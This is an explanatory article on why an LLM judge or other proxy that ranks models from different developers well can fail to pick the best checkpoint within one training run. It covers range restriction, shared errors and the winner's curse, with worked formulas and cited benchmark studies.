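# Why a proxy that ranks different models well can fail when used to choose among versions from one training run

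## What proxies, judges and checkpoints are, and how judges are validated today

Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers in many small steps, and developers periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. A single run can produce dozens of checkpoints, and the last one is not always the best, since training can become unstable or the model can start to fit its training data too closely. Developers commonly give every checkpoint the same prompts, score the answers automatically and keep the checkpoint with the highest score. When there is no answer key, they often prompt a second language model, called a judge, to grade or compare the answers.

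The score is a proxy, an easy-to-obtain measurement that stands in for the quality the team cares about. To check a proxy, researchers compare it with reference labels, which are human ratings or objectively correct answers. They have checked judges this way many times, mostly by testing whether a judge ranks well-known models from different developers in the same order as people do, and judges tend to pass. But the checkpoints of one run are much more alike than models from different developers, so a judge that ranks those models well may still be of little help in choosing a checkpoint.

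### Two selection rules in use

In *InfoMem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions about long documents by reading them in pieces and keeping notes. Every 2 steps of the 120-step training run, they tested the model on the same 128 held-out questions. At the end, they kept the checkpoint that had answered the most questions correctly (the highest validation accuracy), or the earliest such checkpoint if several tied. They fixed this rule before running the final benchmarks so that test results could not influence the choice.

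The roughly 60 tested checkpoints are the candidate pool, and validation accuracy is the selection target, meaning the checkpoint with the highest score is kept. Validation accuracy is a proxy even though no judge is involved, because 128 questions of one type stand in for performance on four quite different benchmarks. Each question counts for about 0.8 percentage points, which is why the rule needs a provision for ties. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a different target, the average reward on the hardest few percent of recent training samples, and also keeps the checkpoint with the highest score.

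Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, used judges to select a model that rewrites web documents in forms such as tutorials and tables, to produce training text for other models. They fine-tuned candidates with different learning rates and numbers of passes over the data, and every candidate rewrote the same 100 documents in four styles. Two large models, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.7, compared the rewrites in pairs. The team used these verdicts to estimate how often each candidate would win against an existing rewriter, SmolLM2-1.7B. The judges' preferences were thus a proxy for the team's ultimate goal, which was to produce text that makes other models better.

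Among the twelve candidates with 550 million parameters, estimated win rates ranged from 19.4% to 28.3%, and the top two were 0.6 points apart. Among the six with 3 billion parameters, the best three scored 38.8%, 38.5% and 38.4%. At the 1-billion size, the team kept a candidate that scored 0.7 points below the leader, and the two confidence intervals overlapped.

### How a judge produces a model's score

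*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three formats that are still used. In single-answer grading, the judge is given one answer and returns a number, and the evaluated model's score is the average over all prompts. In pairwise comparison, the judge is given two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. Reference-guided grading adds a correct solution to the judge's prompt. On ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

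Grading answers one at a time takes little compute, but the grades may miss subtle differences between two models, and they shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison is prone to bias towards one position. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two answers sampled from the same model, it returned the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. To correct for this, they judged each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the verdicts agreed.

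The larger problem with pairs is cost, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, needed 173,250 judgments to compare 22 models with each other on 750 prompts. Comparing every model with a single fixed reference, or anchor, takes about 16,500. A model's score is then its win rate against the anchor:

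win rate = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

Here N is the number of prompts, and v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If the judge has compared many different pairs of models, analysts usually fit a Bradley–Terry model instead. They give each model i a strength sᵢ such that the probability of i beating j is e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ), and choose the strengths that best fit the observed verdicts. Elo ratings use the same idea.

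The best-known benchmarks combine these pieces in different ways. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, list the original set-ups:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Fixed reference | Original judge | Judge's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 | GPT-4 Preview (11/06) | the same model | preference between two answers; win rate corrected for length |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (0314) | GPT-4 Preview (11/06) | five-level verdict, after the judge has written its own answer |
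| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | five-level verdict, corrected for style |
| MT-Bench | 80, multi-turn | none in single-answer mode | GPT-4 | grade from 1 to 10 |

Their own software prompts the judge for two grades from 0 to 10 and converts the difference into a probability. A 10 against a 9 becomes a 57% preference and a 10 against a 1 becomes 94%, so a narrow preference counts for less than a clear one.

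### Measures of agreement

Researchers validate a judge by comparing its scores with people's scores for the same models. Pearson's correlation r is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It approaches 1 when the scores, plotted against each other, lie close to a rising straight line. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's correlation applied to the ranks, so only the order counts. In *OmniCoT* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about panoramic images, two judges put five models in the same order on every metric, which gives ρ = 1.0 however much their raw scores differ.

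Kendall's τ works on pairs of models. Let C be the number of pairs that both lists order the same way and D the number they order differently. Then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For lists with ties, *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant that divides C − D by √((C + D + T)(C + D + U)), where T and U are the numbers of ties in each list.

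Take four invented models:

| Model | Human rating | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 |
| B | 70 | 69 |
| C | 31 | 30 |
| D | 30 | 32 |

Four models make six pairs. The judge and the people rank five of them the same way and disagree only on C and D, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's ρ is 0.80, and Pearson's r is 0.999. Suppose A and B come from other companies, while C and D are two checkpoints of one run. A team that uses this judge to choose between C and D will keep the worse one, even though r is nearly perfect.

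Correlation also differs from agreement on single items. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median correlation of 0.69 between judges and experts across 13 studies, with a range from 0.40 to 0.94, and warned readers to interpret correlation and agreement separately. The figures from Lushtaku and colleagues show how far the two can part. They tested seven judges on battles among 20 models, using Cohen's kappa for single verdicts, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa lay between 0.11 and 0.17. The Spearman correlation for the ranking of the models lay between 0.67 and 0.78. (People do not agree much on such items either: when the researchers re-annotated 200 of them by hand, they reached a kappa of about 0.2.)

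A judge that is only a little better than chance on one comparison can still rank models tolerably, because errors that don't consistently favor one model cancel out over many prompts. The average difference between the models remains, and if it is large, it can be detected despite the noise.

### The usual validation

The standard source of human rankings is Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better reply, and the site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to estimate each model's strength. Zheng and colleagues gathered about 30,000 votes in the site's first month. They also reported that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result did much to establish judges as a method.

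Later benchmarks mostly validated whole rankings. They took the models that appeared both on the new benchmark and in the Arena, ranked them both ways and reported one correlation. According to Xu and colleagues, AlpacaEval reported a Spearman correlation of 0.98, while WildBench, a benchmark of prompts from real users, and Arena-Hard reported Pearson correlations of 0.95 and 0.91. These figures, from the first generation of judge benchmarks in 2023 and 2024, persuaded many people. Xu and colleagues also say that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation, a family of fine-tuning methods, reported results from AlpacaEval alone.

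A correlation depends heavily on the set-up used to measure it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept the judge and the prompts fixed, varied only the anchor, and compared the resulting rankings of their 22 models with the Arena's. Kendall's τ was 0.58 with the best anchor and 0.32 with the worst. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave almost no information about how the other models compare. The correlation also depends on which models are ranked. Lushtaku and colleagues attribute their lower Spearman values to models that were stronger and closer together than those in earlier validations, and Xu and colleagues measured a steep fall in agreement when two models score close together.

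### Judges do rank different models well

The high correlations do not depend on popularity votes. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) replaced human taste with correctness. They took five benchmarks with known answers, covering graduate-level science, school mathematics, factual questions and mixed reasoning, and removed the answer options from the multiple-choice questions. Between 10 and 27 models answered each benchmark. A judge, the open model gpt-oss-20b, then compared pairs of answers without seeing the correct one, and Remeli and Hardt fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to its choices.

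The main reported Spearman correlation between the resulting rankings and the accuracy rankings was above 0.9. On four of the five benchmarks, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 20% of pairs were reversed (τ = 0.6), which is still respectable given that the judge itself answered only 4.9% of those questions correctly. When the same judge marked single answers as right or wrong, the share of reversed pairs rose to 38%.

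A judge can rank models by accuracy on questions it cannot answer partly because some visible habits go together with ability. In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, and rankings built from these alone still reached a τ of 0.68. One such habit is what Remeli and Hardt call echo, where a model fails to stop after its final answer and repeats itself. Less accurate models did this more. In a controlled test with o3 as the judge, on pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong, adding echo to an answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. Echo helps separate weak models from strong ones across many developers, but it seems much less likely to help with two neighbouring checkpoints that have the same habits.

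### Cross-model and within-search validity

Cross-model validity is how well a proxy orders models that differ widely in origin or ability. The Arena correlations and the work of Remeli and Hardt are, on the whole, good evidence of it. Within-search validity is how well a proxy orders the similar candidates from one training run or one search over settings.

A company choosing a vendor's model to buy, a team choosing a base model to fine-tune and a reader of a leaderboard all need cross-model validity. Choosing a checkpoint, a learning rate, a mix of training data or one of several fine-tuned versions requires within-search validity. Many projects need both, for instance when a team uses a judge to pick its best checkpoint and then uses the same judge to compare that checkpoint with a competitor's model. Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt is a separate task, because the candidates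 are texts, not models.

Developers often rely on the first kind of evidence when making the second kind of decision. Xu and colleagues note that model development typically compares systems with the same base model and different training recipes, while the validation sets contain models of fairly different capability. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes the same habit in teams that look at one global figure, such as a correlation of about 0.5, and assume the judge is safe to optimise against.

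Remeli and Hardt removed models from their study until every remaining pair differed by at least one point of accuracy, so that differences in rank would be meaningful. When they restored the removed models on the benchmark that had lost the most, the correlation changed little, as one would expect when most pairs are still far apart. Roberts and colleagues' three best 3-billion-parameter candidates had win rates within 0.4 points of each other. Accuracy and win rate are different scales, but the final candidates in a search for the best checkpoint are often about as close as the models that Remeli and Hardt removed.

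## Why correlation falls when candidates are alike, and what picking the top score then gains

The simplest useful model of a judge treats its score for a model, S, as the model's true quality Q plus an error E:

S = Q + E

Q is the score that a perfect measurement would give on the same scale. E covers everything else that moves the score, such as the luck of which prompts the team drew, randomness in the model's answers and the judge's misreadings of them. Assume for now that errors are equally large for all models, independent from one model to the next and unrelated to quality. Let σ_Q be the standard deviation of true quality among the models, and σ_E that of the error. The variance of the scores is then σ_Q² + σ_E². The covariance of score and quality is σ_Q², because the error adds nothing to it. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives Pearson's correlation:

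r = σ_Q² / (σ_Q · √(σ_Q² + σ_E²)) = σ_Q / √(σ_Q² + σ_E²)

The correlation therefore depends on which models are in the sample as much as on the judge.

Suppose a judge scores models on a 100-point scale with an error of 2 points (one standard deviation). Its developers validate it on models from many companies, whose true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation between the judge's scores and true quality is 10/√104 = 0.98. A team then uses the same judge on the checkpoints of one run, whose true quality has a standard deviation of half a point. The correlation drops to 0.5/√4.25 = 0.24, because the differences in quality are twenty times smaller while the judge's errors are the same size.

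### Range restriction

A correlation shrinks when the things compared vary less than in the original sample, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, discuss a study of 150 diabetic patients in which waist size and body mass index had a correlation of 0.85. The researchers split the patients by body mass index, found a weak or missing correlation in the middle groups, and concluded that waist measurements mattered most for those patients. Bland and Altman replied that any such split lowers the correlation, and they reproduced the effect in a different population. They added that the fitted line is the same within each group, apart from random variation. Similarly, a checkpoint that is truly one point better still gets a score from the judge that is one point higher on average.

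When a team chooses a checkpoint, all its candidates lie within one narrow category, so the correlation within that category is the one that matters. Bland and Altman see no point in looking within categories when the overall relation is clear. That is good advice for someone who wants to know whether two quantities are related, but the team already knows that the judge's scores are related to quality.

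*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) explains that a medical school sees exam results only for the applicants it admitted, and that among these the admission test often correlates weakly with success. In the paper's simulated example, the correlation was 0.57 among all applicants and 0.37 among the admitted fifth. The psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an admission test by how well it orders the people who passed it. Developers make the opposite mistake when they trust a judge on checkpoints because it ranks different companies' models well.

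Psychologists correct for range restriction with a formula due to Thorndike. Turned round, it predicts the correlation in a narrow group from the correlation r in a wide one:

r_narrow = r / √(r² + u²(1 − r²))

Here u is the standard deviation of quality in the wide group divided by that in the narrow group. With r = 0.98 and u = 20, the correlation in the narrow group is again 0.24. If the wide correlation is instead 0.95, the figure that WildBench reported, the narrow correlation is 0.15 for the same u. A small difference between high correlations in the wide group can therefore become a larger difference in the narrow group.

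Zimmermann and colleagues say the formula assumes a linear relation and the same error variance in both groups. The second assumption is the doubtful one for checkpoints.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found evidence that restriction affects automatic metrics that score summaries. For BERTScore, which compares a summary with a human-written one, Kendall's τ with human rankings was 0.77 over all pairs of 16 systems and 0.42 over the fifth of pairs with the closest scores. That fifth is only 24 pairs, so 0.42 is a rough estimate, but the correlation fell, as the algebra predicts.

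### The chance of ordering one pair correctly

A correlation is hard to translate into decisions, so it helps to look at a single pair. Suppose one candidate is truly better than another by d points. The judge orders them correctly unless the difference between the two errors outweighs d. With independent errors, that difference has a standard deviation of √2·σ_E, and the chance of the correct order is

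P(correct) = Φ(d / (√2·σ_E))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. With an error of 2 points, the judge is almost certain to order a pair correctly when the gap is 10 points. It succeeds 64% of the time when the gap is 1 point and 57% of the time when the gap is half a point. A coin would manage 50%.

If quality and error are both normally distributed, the proxy ranks a random pair from a pool correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between proxy score and quality. This probability is 94% for the companies' models and 58% for the checkpoints. The corresponding values of Kendall's τ are 0.87 and 0.16.

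### Errors that the candidates share

The fall to 0.24 is based on the assumption that the judge's errors on two checkpoints are independent, which there is good reason to doubt. Checkpoints from one run answer the same prompts, often in nearly the same words. If the prompts happen to be easy, they are easy for all the checkpoints. If the judge overrates long answers and all the checkpoints write long answers, it overrates all of them. Such an error moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order.

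To put this into the model, split the error into a part C that all candidates share and a part U that belongs to one candidate:

Sᵢ = Qᵢ + C + Uᵢ

When one score is subtracted from another, C drops out:

Sᵢ − Sⱼ = (Qᵢ − Qⱼ) + (Uᵢ − Uⱼ)

If the errors of two candidates have correlation ρ, the part they share accounts for a fraction ρ of the error variance, and the rest has standard deviation σ_U = σ_E·√(1 − ρ). σ_U replaces σ_E in the formulas above. In the table, only ρ varies, while the total error stays at 2 points and the spread of true quality at half a point.

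| Error correlation ρ | Unshared error σ_U (points) | Correlation r within the pool | Chance of ordering a 1-point gap correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.24 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.33 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 87% |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.93 | over 99.9% |

With an error correlation of 0.9, a judge that looked almost useless becomes fairly good. The error correlation would have to be 0.9975 to restore the original 0.98.

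Evaluators rely on the same cancellation when they compare two models question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the standard error of a difference as

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2·SE_A·SE_B·Corr(A, B))

If two scores each have a standard error of 2 points and their correlation is 0.9, the standard error of their difference is 0.89 points, against 2.83 if the scores were independent. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that the variance of the difference can fall to zero when the scores are perfectly correlated. When an updated model is compared with its base, some of the noise cancels exactly. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that where both models give the identical response, the difference is zero under every judge.

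The 0.9 in the example is an assumption, and the nearest measured figure comes from a different task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi estimates (rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up). Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from two different models. Those are errors in the models' own answers, whereas here we care about the errors a judge makes when reading answers. Still, the figures make it plausible that near-identical sources share more error than distant ones.

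Even so, a high error correlation does not guarantee a high r, because r depends only on the ratio of σ_U to σ_Q. As checkpoints become more alike, both the unshared error and the true differences shrink, and r falls if the true differences shrink faster. This can happen with sampling noise, which is one component of the error. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study tests on which each answer is either right or wrong, so only questions on which two versions get different results affect the measured gap. If these make up a fraction q of a test's N questions, the true gap cannot exceed q, while the sampling noise is about √(q/N). If q falls from 20% to 5%, the largest possible true gap falls to a quarter of its former size, but the noise only halves.

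The judge's errors may not cancel between early and late checkpoints either, because training can change the traits that cause those errors, such as length or tone.

So the same judge, with the same total error and validation result of 0.98, could have a correlation of 0.24, 0.62 or 0.93 within the run. Neither the validation result nor the algebra determines which. Finding out requires comparing the judge with reference labels on candidates from the search itself, or at least on candidates that are about as similar to each other.

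### What choosing the highest score gains

A team that keeps one checkpoint wants to know how much better it is than one picked at random, and doesn't need a full ranking. Suppose the pool holds n independent candidates whose quality and unshared errors are normally distributed. Let m be the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This value is 0.85 for 3 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 2.32 for 60, about the number of checkpoints Han and colleagues tested.

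With 60 checkpoints and independent errors, the scores have a standard deviation of √4.25 = 2.06 points, so the top score is 2.32 × 2.06 = 4.8 points above average. The true quality of that checkpoint is only about 0.28 points above average. A perfect judge would have picked a checkpoint 2.32 × 0.5 = 1.16 points better than average. The team therefore got 24% of the possible gain, which equals the correlation.

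Recovery is the share of the possible gain over a random pick that choosing the top score achieves. Whenever this model holds, recovery equals the correlation within the pool. The proof takes four steps.

1. For jointly normal quantities, the best prediction of quality from score is a straight line. A candidate whose score is x points above the pool average has an expected quality of b·x above average, with b = σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_U²). This b is r². Because the candidates are independent, the other candidates' scores add nothing to the prediction, so it also applies to the winner.
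2. The winner's expected lead in score is m·σ_S, where σ_S = √(σ_Q² + σ_U²) is the standard deviation of the scores around their shared error.
3. Its expected lead in quality is therefore r²·m·σ_S. Since r = σ_Q/σ_S, this equals r·m·σ_Q.
4. A perfect judge would gain m·σ_Q. Dividing the one by the other leaves r.

The number of candidates cancels out of the recovery, so a bigger pool raises only the gain, and not by much. Doubling the pool to 120 checkpoints raises the expected gain from 0.28 to 0.31 points, while keeping the original 60 and halving the error from 2 points to 1 raises it to 0.52. If the error stays at 2 points but is correlated at 0.9 across the 60 checkpoints, the gain is 0.72 points and the recovery is 62%.

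The result also gives the within-pool correlation a practical meaning. A correlation of 0.24 sounds negligible, and a team might conclude that it should ignore the judge altogether. But it corresponds to about a quarter of the available improvement, which may be worth having if the evaluation is cheap. (Recovery can also be measured directly when the whole pool has reference labels, without assuming anything about the shape of the errors.)

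Hu and Tang use a version of the same model and tested it in real searches. Language models from the Qwen family repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions or solving school mathematics, producing four candidate rewrites per round. Hu and Tang scored every candidate on 600 held-out questions, then split these questions at random, picked the best candidate of each round on one part and checked its lead on the other. When they picked with 16 questions, the winner's true lead over the other candidates was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. In Hu and Tang's model, this ratio is r², so within-pool correlations between 0.1 and 0.7 would produce this range.

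The model predicted the ratio well, with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings and test sizes from 8 to 256 questions. Its predictions were too optimistic where a few rewrites were extremely bad, because a normal distribution doesn't account for such outliers. Using the actual distribution of effects instead reduced the average error to 0.034. The candidates were rewritten instructions scored against an answer key, so the experiment is evidence about the selection arithmetic but doesn't show how large a judge's errors are.

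### The winner's curse

In the running example, the winning checkpoint scores 4.8 points above average but is only 0.28 points better than average. The remaining 4.5 points are luck. A candidate gets the top score partly by being good and partly by having a favorable error, and the error matters more when the candidates are more alike. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Statisticians usually call this the winner's curse when the error arises from picking a winner among competitors.

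Smith and Winkler's basic example has three options, each with an estimate whose error has a standard deviation of one. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. Their results for options that differ in quality are in a correction they published in 2007, after a reader found that their simulation had understated the effect.

| Gap between neighboring options (in error SDs) | Average overstatement (in error SDs) | Chance of choosing the best |
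|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 42% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

In the example with independent errors, the standard deviation of checkpoint quality is a quarter of the error's, so checkpoints belong near the top of this table, where the highest-scoring candidate is least likely to be the best and its score overstates its quality the most. Models from different companies are mostly further down.

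Leaderboards of different models have the same problem near the top, where entries are close. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew new sets of tasks from the 500, re-ranked the entries and measured how far each draw's leader exceeded its own score on all the tasks. After rescaling to the full test, they estimated that the top score was overstated by 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated overstatement. Among entries of equal ability, scores near the top of a ranking tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low.

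Their figure covers only chance variation in which tasks are on the test. If a judge does the scoring, its mistakes in scoring particular candidates add more error, which resampling the prompts cannot reveal.

#### Bias matters less than variance

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that low variance in a selection score matters at least as much as the unbiasedness researchers often praise. An unbiased score is right on average, but if it varies widely, it can pick a different candidate on each sample. A score that is always five points too high still picks the right candidate every time. In the notation above, that constant bias is part of C, and only U can cause a wrong choice.

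They showed the damage with small classifiers. In one experiment they generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each and tuned the classifier's settings step by step to minimise an estimate of its error. The estimate kept falling, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, as the tuning fitted chance patterns in the sample. They call this over-fitting in model selection, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. In another experiment, increasing the validation set from 64 to 256 examples brought the chosen settings closer to the best ones.

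#### Similar winning scores prove little

When a team repeats the whole search with fresh prompts, the winner can get about the same score each time even if that score is too high. Biau (2026) gives an example in *The Random Analyst*. A researcher computes 2,981 independent estimates of a quantity whose true value is zero, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and reports the largest. The reported value averages 0.354 and varies by only about 0.033 between repetitions, a third as much as a single estimate chosen in advance. The repetitions therefore agree closely on a wrong answer, even though two of them select the same estimate only once in 2,981 times. For checkpoints, a more useful check is whether the repeated search picks the same checkpoint, or one of about the same quality.

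Biau also considers shared errors and reaches the same result as above. A fluctuation that moves all candidates together "cannot be amplified by selecting among them". With an error correlation of 0.9, the winner in the running example leads by 1.9 points in score and 0.72 in quality, so its score overstates its lead by about 1.2 points, down from 4.5.

#### Correcting the reported score

The usual remedy is to score the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it. Biau shows that this removes the bias in his model, because the new errors are independent of the old ones. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and the final instruction on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

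This remedy only partly works for a judge. Fresh prompts replace the error that came from the old prompts, but if the judge overrates one checkpoint's habit of, say, restating the question, it will do so on the new prompts too. Only a better measurement, such as human ratings, can expose that error.

A team can also shrink the winner's lead over the average by multiplying it by r². In the running example, this reduces the lead from 4.8 points to 0.28. Hu and Tang estimated the factor from the scores within a search. With 16 questions, the winners' measured lead exceeded their held-out lead by 5.0 points on average, and after shrinking the two were within 0.6 points of each other. But shrinking does not help the team choose among candidates whose errors are the same size, because it pulls every score towards the average by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

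The winner's curse can help when a team keeps the winner and later compares an update with it on the same questions, because the update has to beat the old winner's lucky score. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves that this reuse still controls the rate of false upgrades if the questions are marked right or wrong and the update is specified independently of them. Hu and Tang found a pattern consistent with this. With 16 reused questions, changes accepted against an already selected instruction overstated their gain by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points implied by their model for fresh questions. They suspect that the same mechanism can also block real improvements, but their experiments did not isolate it.

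### Where the model stops applying

The 60 checkpoints from one run are not independent candidates, since checkpoint 31 usually differs little from checkpoint 30 in quality or error. Biau shows that near-duplicates add little for a search to exploit, so the possible gain and the overstatement are both smaller than the figures for 60 independent checkpoints suggest. If the pool behaved like ten independent checkpoints, a perfect choice would gain 0.77 points, and choosing with the judge that has independent errors would gain 0.19.

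Recovery can also differ from correlation. Suppose quality stays constant over stretches of six checkpoints, while each checkpoint's score has its own independent error. Picking the checkpoint with the highest score then gains about 0.26 of the possible 0.77 points, a recovery of 34% at a correlation of 0.24. Averaging the six scores in each stretch and choosing the stretch with the highest average gains about 0.40 points. Smoothing the scores along the run can therefore improve the choice, provided that quality changes more slowly than the error.

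Even if the score is pure noise (r = 0), picking the top scorer loses no quality on average compared with picking at random. The winner is a random checkpoint, so its expected quality is exactly the pool average. The team has still wasted the evaluation, and with independent errors of 2 points it will report a score that is 4.6 points too high. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, makes the corresponding point about decisions in general, that people overestimate the value of the option they choose, but the choice itself need not be bad.

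This reassurance holds only if the alternative was a random pick. Most teams have a better default, such as the last checkpoint of a run that went well. If that checkpoint is truly half a point better than the pool's average, using a judge that gains 0.28 points over the average leaves the team 0.22 points worse off than keeping the default. After the first round of Hu and Tang's searches, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace, and the average rewrite was between 0.2 and 13.5 points worse. Their model implies that if every candidate in the pool is equally harmful, a team that accepts whatever scores higher will get steadily worse results while each step appears to be an improvement. They saw such a decline in exploratory runs, but not in their preregistered runs.

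Widening the pool has a similar risk if the new candidates are worse on average. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier with few adjustable settings to a more flexible version that includes the first as a special case. With perfect selection, the flexible version would never do worse. On a heart disease data set, the flexible version had the better selection score (an estimated squared error of 37.0, against 42.6 for the simpler one) but misclassified more new cases (22.8% against 16.7%). The simpler version was significantly better on most of the 13 data sets and significantly worse on only one.

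All of this also assumes the error is unrelated to quality. If the judge's unshared errors favor the worse checkpoints strongly enough, r falls below zero, and choosing the highest score does worse than choosing at random.

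## How well judges agree with people when two models score close together

Range restriction implies that a judge agrees less with people when the models are close, but the size of the drop has to be measured. Deutsch and colleagues devised a simple way to do this for metrics that score summaries. They took every pair of systems with both automatic scores and human ratings, dropped the pairs whose automatic scores differed by more than a chosen margin, and computed Kendall's τ on the rest. If the margin is wide enough to include every pair, the result is the ordinary τ.

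In a survey of recent summarization papers, new systems beat earlier ones by an average of 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, a metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, so 0.5 points is a realistic margin to test. Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE-1's rank correlation (τ) with human ratings was 0.45 on one data set (16 systems) and 0.73 on another (25 systems). For pairs less than 0.5 points apart, τ fell to 0.08 and 0.0, respectively. The 0.08 comes from 24 pairs, so ROUGE-1 ordered about 13 of them as people did and 11 the other way. Most of its apparent agreement with people came from systems 5 or 10 points apart.

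Because τ over all pairs is positive, Deutsch and colleagues expect summaries to improve on average over a long series of reported ROUGE gains, even if many of the individual gains are not real.

### Eight evaluators of language models

Xu and colleagues applied the same method to automatic evaluators of language models. They tested Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, WildBench, three versions of AlpacaEval and two of MixEval (a set of existing benchmark questions chosen to resemble what users ask). They used Chatbot Arena scores from May 2024 as the human ranking. The Arena had 46 usable models in common with AlpacaEval and 21 with WildBench.

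They also estimated that recent papers typically report improvements of about 2 points on most of the evaluators and 0.5 points on MT-Bench. The table gives τ for all pairs and for pairs whose scores differ by less than each margin.

| Evaluator | All pairs | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 0.869 | 0.263 | 0.280 | 0.196 | 0.517 | 0.730 |
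| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.083 | 0.116 | 0.319 | 0.616 | 0.763 |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 0.583 | −0.617 | −0.087 | −0.140 | 0.235 | 0.336 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | −0.083 | 0.000 | 0.207 | 0.325 | 0.470 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.200 | 0.142 | 0.384 | 0.333 | 0.633 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | −0.600 | −0.250 | 0.076 | 0.555 | 0.739 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.349 | 0.583 | 0.746 | 0.788 | 0.788 |

If there are no ties, the share of pairs put in the same order as the Arena is (1 + τ)/2. The length-corrected AlpacaEval, the version most papers use, therefore agrees with the Arena on about 93% of all pairs, but on only about 60% of pairs less than two points apart. At the typical margin of improvement, every τ in the table is below 0.4.

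On MT-Bench, τ is 0.349 at the benchmark's typical gain of 0.5 points. The τ of 0.746 for gaps below 2 points makes MT-Bench look like an exception, but 2 points is a large gap on a scale from 1 to 10. In the original MT-Bench study, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and Vicuna-13B, a much weaker open model, scored 6.39, so a 2-point cutoff would count even these two models as close.

WildBench is missing from the table because Xu and colleagues left out margins with fewer than 15 pairs. In a separate analysis, they report a comparatively good τ of 0.455 for pairs less than 2 points apart. According to the scores they list for all 21 models, this margin contains 11 pairs, and WildBench orders eight of them correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time, and one more mistake would lower τ to 0.27.

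### The reference model

WildBench compares each model with three reference models of different strength and averages the results. With any one reference alone, τ was above 0.85 over all pairs of models, but for pairs less than 2 points apart it was −0.333, 0.000 or −0.429, depending on the reference.

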